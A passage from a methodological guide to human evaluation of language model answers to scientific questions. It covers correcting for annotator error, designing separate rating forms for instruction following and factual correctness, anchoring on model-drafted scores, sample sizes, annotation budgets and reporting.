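$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.883 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.87 = 0.90 for instruction following and (0.73 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.60 for correctness, which recovers the full 30-point gap.

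In practice, evaluators have to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers with trusted labels as well as ordinary ratings (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). They estimate $q_1$ as the share of truly good answers that passed, and $q_0$ as the share of truly bad answers that failed. That paper and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply the formula to model judges, but the algebra is the same for people.

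A small calibration set makes the result imprecise. If the set contains 100 false answers and annotators catch 60, the 95% confidence interval for $q_0$ runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. With those two values, the formula gives a correctness rate from 51% to 66%, and so a gap of 24 to 39 points, before allowing for any other uncertainty. The uncertainty grows as $J$ falls, because the formula divides by $J$. With very poor annotators, the formula can produce rates below zero or above 100%.

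Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites earlier work from epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one. Fiedler's own concern is comparisons between models. Calibrating on one model's answers and reusing the result for others can mislead, because a judge may find errors more easily in some models' answers. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam collection, the model judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In one of Fiedler's real comparisons, using the same correction for both models favoured the weaker one with high confidence.

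Human annotators could make the same mistake when rating confident and cautious models. Suppose two models are both correct 60% of the time, and annotators catch 70% of the cautious model's false answers but only 45% of the confident one's. If they also wrongly fault 5% of each model's correct answers, they will mark 69% of the cautious model's answers correct and 79% of the confident one's. Correcting both rates with the average $q_0$, the share of false answers caught, of 0.575 gives 50.5% and 69.5%. The correction widens the gap from 10 points to 19, although the models are equally accurate.

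An alternative, PPI++, starts with the rate in the trusted labels and adjusts it based on how ordinary ratings differ between the calibration set and the full set. It was more stable in Fiedler's simulations, but it generally needs trusted labels for every model being compared.

Neither method yields the joint rate when the evaluator applies it to each quality separately. Estimating the joint rate requires a calibration set with trusted labels for both qualities on the same answers, which shows how often annotators put an answer that belongs in one cell into another. Both methods also assume that the trusted labels are true. If the experts who supply them never check the citations, answers with invented references will still count as correct in the corrected rate.

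## Designing the ratings for scientific questions

To measure the gap between instruction following and factual correctness, an evaluator needs two independent ratings of the same answers, from people who can catch both kinds of failure. This is difficult for scientific questions because few people can check the claims, experts may disagree, and the evidence changes, so much of the work comes before anyone rates an answer.

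### Preparing the questions

The first step is to screen the questions, because a faulty question can make a good model look bad. A specialist checks whether each question assumes something untrue and whether it gives enough information for a competent person to answer. For example, "At what temperature does water boil on the mountain?" doesn't give the altitude. Questions with false premises can stay if the evaluator wants to see how models handle them, but they belong in a separate group, with a note that correcting the premise counts as following the request.

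A model can do part of the screening. *RESEARCHQA* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to draw 21,400 questions from survey articles in 75 research fields. The model scored each question from 1 to 10 on whether it made sense by itself and on how much good answers to it could vary. The researchers discarded questions that scored below 7 on the first scale or above 4 on the second, along with any that contained phrases such as "this study", which refer to a text the reader doesn't have. Then 31 annotators, nearly all PhD students, checked samples of the material for $25 an hour. They rated about 83% of the questions as explicit or largely explicit, so roughly one in six still needed a person to repair or remove it.

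Next, the evaluator turns each requirement into a separate yes-or-no question, before seeing any answers, so that the models' behaviour doesn't influence the list. The list should include a length limit if long answers would otherwise have an advantage. When Li and colleagues removed their 250-word limit, one research agent's average answer grew from 267 words to 1,431, and the share of rubric points its answers covered, as scored by a model judge, rose from 76.2% to 85.3%.

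The evaluator also collects evidence, records its date, and writes a reference answer. For the Everest question, the evidence would be the steam tables and the record of summit pressures. Many answers are correct, so the reference should be a rule. An answer counts as correct if its pressure is from 323 to 339 hPa and its temperature is within one kelvin of the steam tables' value at that pressure. If it gives no pressure, it counts as correct if its temperature is within one kelvin of 344.5 K.

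A date is of little use unless annotators also know what to do with newer evidence. Li and colleagues told models to use no sources published after the survey behind each question, but about 30% of the sources the models cited were newer. Citing newer sources barely affected the models' coverage scores, but it could change a verdict on factual correctness. Annotators should therefore accept a newer source if it is better and record that they used it.

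If a model drafts the rubric, a specialist should approve every item. Li and colleagues' annotators judged that 13% of the items in the final rubrics did not deserve even a sentence in an answer. When the model wrote items without consulting the survey, annotators flagged 11% as wrong, unclear or empty, partly because some items cited papers that do not exist.

Most of these rubric items test whether an answer covers a point rather than whether the answer is correct. For example, one item checks whether an answer mentions that a partial knee replacement preserves a particular ligament. An answer could mention this and be wrong about everything else, so such items belong with the requirements.

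### Two forms

Annotators use one form to rate requirements and another to rate claims. The requirements form shows the request and the answer but no reference, because an annotator who sees "345 K" beside answer B ("About 373 K, assuming an air pressure of 337 hPa") may conclude that B doesn't give the boiling point. The claims form shows the evidence and a version of the question without its constraints ("At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?"). An annotator who doesn't know the user wanted kelvin can't mark down a true answer for being in Celsius.

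Here is a requirements form for the Everest question.

1. Assume that everything the answer says about the world is true. Does it give the boiling point of water on the summit?
2. Is the temperature in kelvin?
3. Does the answer state the pressure it assumes?
4. Is the requested information easy to find?
5. What kind of reply is this: an answer, a correction of the question, a statement that the question has no answer, a question back to the user, or a refusal?

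An answer follows the instruction if the first four items are all marked yes. The fifth item identifies answers that need a fact check before they get credit, such as corrections, or that need to be counted separately, such as refusals.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) uses a similar instruction. Annotators judged whether each of 300 claims was relevant to the prompt while "treating the claim as true". They also judged whether the evidence supported the claim, with "cannot tell" as an option, and did not see the labels that programs had assigned.

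For the claims form, one person first splits each answer into claims, so that every annotator labels the same list. Annotators then give each claim one of four labels.

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence backs the whole claim, and no equally good source contradicts it |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence shows that part of the claim is false, and nothing equally strong supports that part |
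| Unverifiable | The annotator can find no good evidence either way |
| Contested | Good sources conflict, but the answer presents one side as settled |

The first two definitions follow *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), in which experts checked claims in long research reports written by AI. Its third label, "inconclusive", covers both missing and conflicting evidence. Separating the two helps because a longer search may settle an unverifiable claim but probably not a contested one.

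The annotator also notes the source and marks whether the claim is central, meaning that the answer's main point depends on it. The annotator identifies the main point from the answer alone, even if the user asked for something else, so that a true answer to the wrong question doesn't fail on both forms. An answer is correct if all its central claims are supported, and the evaluator counts errors in other claims separately.

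The requirements form gives these results for the four Everest answers, all of which also pass the fourth item.

| Answer | Gives a boiling point | In kelvin | States a pressure | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "About 345 K, assuming an air pressure of 337 hPa." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: "About 373 K, assuming an air pressure of 337 hPa." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: "About 72 °C." | Yes | No | No | No |
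| D: "About 100 °C." | Yes | No | No | No |

The claims form gives these.

| Answer | Central claim | Label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Water boils at about 345 K on the summit | Supported | Yes |
| A | 337 hPa is a realistic summit pressure | Supported | Yes |
| B | Water boils at about 373 K on the summit | Contradicted | No |
| B | 337 hPa is a realistic summit pressure | Supported | No |
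| C | Water boils at about 72 °C on the summit | Supported | Yes |
| D | Water boils at about 100 °C on the summit | Contradicted | No |

The last column gives the verdict on the whole answer, which is why B's realistic pressure does not save it.

The instructions also have to specify which form omissions count on. In *Autorubric* (2026), a second round of labelling matched the original yes-or-no labels for factual accuracy with a kappa of 0.62, and the disagreements were typically about whether an omission was a factual fault. With these two forms, an omission counts on the requirements form unless it makes one of the remaining claims false.

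### Collecting the ratings

Annotators should first try both forms on a few questions outside the test, so that the evaluator can rewrite any item that they interpret differently from one another. Su and colleagues did the same for their model judges in *SciIF*. But better agreement doesn't guarantee better ratings. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. This trial should therefore include some answers whose correct ratings the evaluator already knows.

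During the main round, the evaluator hides which model wrote each answer so that the model's reputation doesn't affect the ratings. The evaluator also shuffles the answers separately for each annotator to spread the effects of tiredness across the models. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims, but their performance fell later in the session. If one model's answers always came last, more of its errors would go unnoticed.

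Among the real answers, the evaluator plants some with known faults. Each should fail in a way that distinguishes the two forms.

| Planted answer | Follows | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement but gives a false result | Yes | No |
| Gives a true result in the wrong unit | No | Yes |
| Gives a true answer to a different question | No | Yes |

The last kind, which Hosking and colleagues used as decoys, tests for the halo effect. It needs to be in full sentences, because a fragment such as "About 72 °C" would become false if the evaluator moved it to a question about sea level.

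Planted faults can easily test the wrong thing. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) altered answers to scientific questions to see whether model judges would lower their scores. One test of correctness added a sentence about the United States beating France 98–87 at basketball to an answer about nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean. This fit the paper's definition of correctness, which was accurate representation of the supplied abstracts. But the sentence is true, so an annotator rating factual correctness would be right to accept it.

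To measure agreement, at least two people must rate some of the same answers on each form without seeing each other's ratings. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a health assistant for mothers, 16 of the answers had one expert rater, 25 had two, and 18 had three. For *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the first annotator also relabelled 20 earlier claims after the researchers had renamed and shuffled them. Relabelling takes little work and shows whether an annotator's labels are consistent.

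A third person then settles the disagreements by checking the evidence, and the evaluator keeps the original ratings to calculate agreement. The third person should also review some answers the first two agreed on, since both may have missed the same error.

### Overall preferences and separate ratings

Asking experts which answer they prefer is quicker than having them rate each quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, studied what the quicker method leaves out. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which AI systems answer computer science questions with long, cited reports.

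A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four qualities. Coverage is the share of necessary points the report includes, and relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that the citations fully support. None of the four measures factual correctness, since even the citation scores only measure whether a source supports a claim.

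Five experts, paid an average of $31 an hour, provided judgements to compare with the judge's scores. In the first experiment, they ranked three reports on the same question by overall preference, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which yielded 600 pairs of reports. They agreed on 55.0% of the pairs when a tie called by only one expert counted as a disagreement, and on 82.9% under a more lenient count.

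The preferences were most useful for ranking whole systems. Across six systems, the judge's scores and the experts' preferences had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.40, where 1 means two rankings match and −1 means one reverses the other. For individual reports, the correlation was only 0.25. The figure for systems is imprecise because it is based on only six systems, and it rose to 0.70 when the researchers left out one of them, Elicit.

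Experts ranked Elicit fifth and the judge ranked it second. Hwang and colleagues had converted all the reports to the same format to reduce bias, and they suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse to people. Evaluators who reformat answers to hide their origin should check that the answers are still easy to read.

In two further experiments, experts rated each quality separately before ranking the reports overall. Rating and ranking three reports took 90 minutes. In one experiment, four "near-experts" chose 20 existing questions close to their fields. In the other, five "deep experts", including the same four, wrote 25 questions about topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often the judge's score for a quality gave the same winner, or the same tie, as the experts' overall preference, and how often it matched their rating of that quality in the same way.

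| Quality | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: separate rating | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: separate rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

The experts' agreement with the judge on coverage more than doubled when they rated coverage directly. They had been answering a different question when they gave their preferences, so an evaluator who had only those preferences would have wrongly concluded that the judge was very bad at measuring coverage. Agreement on citation precision hardly changed, perhaps partly because the experts and the judge had checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. They agreed with it 69% of the time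 on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported one.

The experts also had different priorities in their overall preferences. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. An overall preference therefore can't replace ratings of instruction following and factual correctness.

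Hwang and colleagues recommend using preferences to compare systems and separate ratings to study particular qualities. They also show that agreement depends on which systems are compared. Experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs when the reports came from the best and worst systems, but on 55.3% when they came from the best two. Agreement can therefore be high just because the systems differ greatly in quality.

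### How much expertise annotators need

Hwang and colleagues also conclude that deeper expertise changes people's judgements. The judge's overall scores matched the near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and the deep experts' on 57.3%. The evidence is weak because it covers only 60 pairs for near-experts and 75 for deep experts. The 7.7-point difference has a standard error of more than 8 points, even if the pairs are independent. The questions, one of the experts and one of the systems also changed between the two experiments.

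In a follow-up that gives better evidence, the researchers showed experts 151 cases where the experts had disagreed with the judge about whether a passage was relevant. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own verdicts about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. In the remaining cases, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's verdict, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective. People with less specific knowledge may therefore be easier to persuade, which matters if they can see a model's ratings while they work.

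Near-specialists can fill in the requirements form because they know enough to understand what the user wanted. The claims form needs specialists, though even they make many mistakes. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field and told them that hidden test claims would affect their pay. A quarter of the items were test claims, and the students labelled only 60.8% of these correctly.

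Of the 143 test claims, 120 were false, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The students' actual score means they failed to reject at least 33 false claims. A single accuracy figure depends on the proportion of false claims in the test, so it is better to report separately how many false claims annotators rejected and how many true ones they accepted.

A second specialist helps less if they work in a slightly different field. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, such annotators often deferred to the first one, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. This is another reason to hide the first annotator's labels from the second. A specialist may also overlook things outside the science, as when Martin-Boyle and colleagues' scientists failed to check citations, so the claims form should ask for those checks explicitly.

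### One annotator or two, and yes/no or a scale

Ideally, different people fill in the two forms, so that an impression formed on one cannot carry over to the other. A competition for older text generators, described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), used a similar approach. Crowdworkers rated how natural a text sounded without seeing the data it was supposed to express, and rated its overall quality in a separate task. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey, reports that separate tasks make ratings of different qualities less correlated but cost more.

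A lower correlation between the two ratings doesn't necessarily mean they have improved, because good models may do well on both qualities and careless ratings also reduce correlations. Statistical estimates of the halo effect can also vary widely with the data used for calibration. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, produced estimates of 0.00 to 0.26 for human raters when calibrated on human scores alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 for the same raters when model judges were included. Planting answers to the wrong question is a more direct test.

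These studies did not test whether using separate annotators measures the gap between instruction following and factual correctness more accurately. If the budget allows only one group of annotators, they can complete the requirements form for every answer before seeing any evidence, then complete the claims form with the answers in a new order.

Yes-or-no items suit both forms because the four cells require a pass or a fail on each. They also avoid arguments over small differences. *VideoWeaver* (2026), on AI-generated video, notes that evaluators may interpret "slightly coherent" and "mostly coherent" differently. It uses yes-or-no ratings to diagnose problems and human rankings to compare systems. Yes-or-no ratings can still be hard, however, and three annotators gave the same label in only 67% of cases.

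A comparison in *EpiQAL* (2026) seems to support yes-or-no ratings more strongly. Three students rated the quality of epidemiology questions as poor, acceptable or good. Exact agreement ranged from 47.5% to 68.8% across three sets of questions, but rose to 91.5–95.0% when the researchers counted "acceptable" and "good" as the same rating. Some of this rise is automatic, because merging two categories can never lower exact agreement. Still, it shows that most of the students' disagreements were between "acceptable" and "good". An evaluator who needs to distinguish acceptable answers from good ones can count how many requirements each answer meets.

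### Scores drafted by a model

Evaluators can save specialists' time by having a model fill in a form and asking people to correct it. The danger is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first judgement they see.

*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which ten teams built automatic judges and tried to match human ratings of 640 long research reports. Four AI systems had written the reports in response to 40 questions. For instruction following, comprehensiveness and insight, a model first retrieved evidence and proposed a score, and people then revised the score where they thought it necessary. For readability, two people rated each report from 0 to 10 without a proposed score, and a third joined if their scores differed substantially.

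The organisers report an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.76 for agreement between annotators, apparently on readability. This version of the coefficient measures the reliability of the annotators' average score. With two annotators, 0.76 corresponds to about 0.61 for a single annotator.

If the drafts anchored people, automatic judges should match the final human scores more closely on the qualities with drafted scores, since a model had helped to set them. As predicted, the best rank correlation with the human scores was 0.69 for both comprehensiveness and insight, which had drafted scores, and 0.52 for readability, which did not. But instruction following also had drafted scores, and its best correlation was only 0.54. The qualities also differ in how hard they are to judge, so these correlations can't show whether the drafts anchored people. The number of drafts that people changed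 would be more informative, but Chen and colleagues do not report it.

Anchoring can be strong. In a controlled experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with labels suggested by GPT-4 and some without. A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they had not seen its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they had. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, although those who saw them also had to answer an extra question about them.

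The suggestions also made the model look better. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels that people had chosen with its help. The task was subjective and the annotators were not experts, so the effect may be smaller for specialists checking a fact such as a boiling point.

Huang and colleagues got better results with a different order, in which experts first labelled claims without help. An AI agent then challenged some of the labels and supplied its evidence. The experts, who knew that both they and the agent could be wrong, decided whether to revise their labels. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%.

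In the first of those rounds, the experts accepted 80% of the agent's correct challenges and rejected 83% of its incorrect ones. They had real evidence to weigh and had already committed to an answer. But the study had no group that rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

Anchoring especially affects the gap between the two ratings if a model drafts only one of the forms. Suppose unaided annotators would pass 80 of 100 answers on instruction following, and a lenient model would pass the same 80 plus 10 more. If annotators accept eight of those extra passes, the instruction-following pass rate rises to 88%. With no drafts for the claims form, the gap grows by eight percentage points although the answers are the same. It is safer for people to complete both forms unaided and to use a model only afterwards, to challenge their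 ratings with evidence.

### How many answers, and what they cost

The size of the sample depends on the smallest gap that the evaluator wants to detect. Let $\Delta$ be that gap and $\psi$ the share of answers that pass exactly one of the two tests. The usual formula for paired yes-or-no results, which *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* applies to two medical screening tests, is

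$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{\psi - \Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits to 5% the chance of reporting a gap where none exists, and $z_{\beta} = 0.842$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as $\Delta$. For a gap of 10 points, $\Delta = 0.10$.

| Answers that pass exactly one test | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77 |
| 20% | 155 |
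| 35% | 273 |
| 50% | 391 |

The first row is the minimum, because a gap of 10 points requires at least 10% of answers to pass only one test. The 35% in the third row matches the earlier worked example of 200 answers. An evaluator who doesn't know this share can estimate it from a pilot.

McNemar's test is the standard way to check the result. It uses only the two mixed cells, which count the pairs whose two outcomes differ. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends either the ordinary version or the mid-p version, because the better-known exact version needs more pairs to reach the same power.

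Rating errors increase the sample needed because they usually shrink the measured gap. If annotators detect both kinds of failure equally well and have a Youden's $J$ of 0.8, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 8. Detecting an 8-point gap takes about 430 answers if 35% of them still pass exactly one test. With 300 answers, the chance of detecting the gap falls from 84% to 65%.

An evaluator with money for more ratings can spend it on new questions or on extra annotators for the same ones. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that more items helped most when the measure counted how often one model beat another, while more ratings per item helped most when it averaged the size of errors. The gap is based on counts of answers, so new questions are probably the better use of the money once enough answers have two ratings to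 measure agreement. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that allowing for differences between raters requires larger budgets, so the numbers in the table are minimums.

Here is a budget for 300 questions with one short answer each, of about six claims. The times are assumptions.

| Work | Items | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the question, evidence and reference | 300 | 30 | 150 |
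| Requirements form, two annotators per answer | 600 | 5 | 50 |
| Claims form, one specialist per answer | 300 | 24 | 120 |
| Claims form, second specialist for a third of answers | 100 | 24 | 40 |
| Planted answers, one annotator per form | 60 | 29 | 29 |
| Settle disagreements | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | | 409 |

At $30 an hour, the 409 hours of work come to $12,270. Two annotators could complete the requirements forms in about 28 hours each, and four specialists could complete the claims forms in 46 hours each. Preparation is the largest item, but the questions can be reused. Testing a second model on them would add 259 hours, or $7,770.

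The 29 minutes for both forms is close to the 30 minutes per report that Hwang and colleagues' experts needed, though their reports were longer. Difficult claims can take much longer to check. Experts spent over 400 hours on the 944 claims in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking all six claims in an answer would take two and a half hours. For long reports, specialists may have to check the central claims and only a sample of the rest.

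Sixty planted answers are enough to reveal a careless annotator but too few to correct the final rates.

### What to publish

The most important result is the full two-by-two table. Suppose a model refuses eight of the 300 questions and asks for clarification on four. The other 288 answers might be distributed like this.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 170 | 66 | 236 |
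| Does not follow | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Total | 190 | 98 | 288 |

The instruction-following rate is 81.9%, the correctness rate is 66.0%, and the joint rate is 59.0%. The gap between the first two is 16.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 22, using the paired standard error. The 12 replies left out of the table should be reported next to it.

Unverifiable and contested claims also need their own counts. If 10 of the 66 answers in the upper right cell failed only because a central claim was unverifiable, treating them as correct would reduce the gap to 12.5 points. Publishing both figures shows how much the result depends on that decision. *Beyond fabrication* treats disputed labels similarly, reporting its results once with the first annotator's labels and again using only the claims on which both annotators agreed.

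Researchers should report, separately for each form, how often annotators agreed before any disagreements were settled and how they did on the planted answers. Readers also need to know whether the annotators were people or models, what they knew about the subject, how long they took, and whether they saw drafted scores.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a template for recording the details of a human evaluation. For each quality, researchers state whether they judged the output by itself, against the input, or against something outside the system. The evaluator should also publish the exact wording of both rating forms, the rubric for each question, and the evidence with its dates, so that others can re-rate the same answers when the evidence changes.
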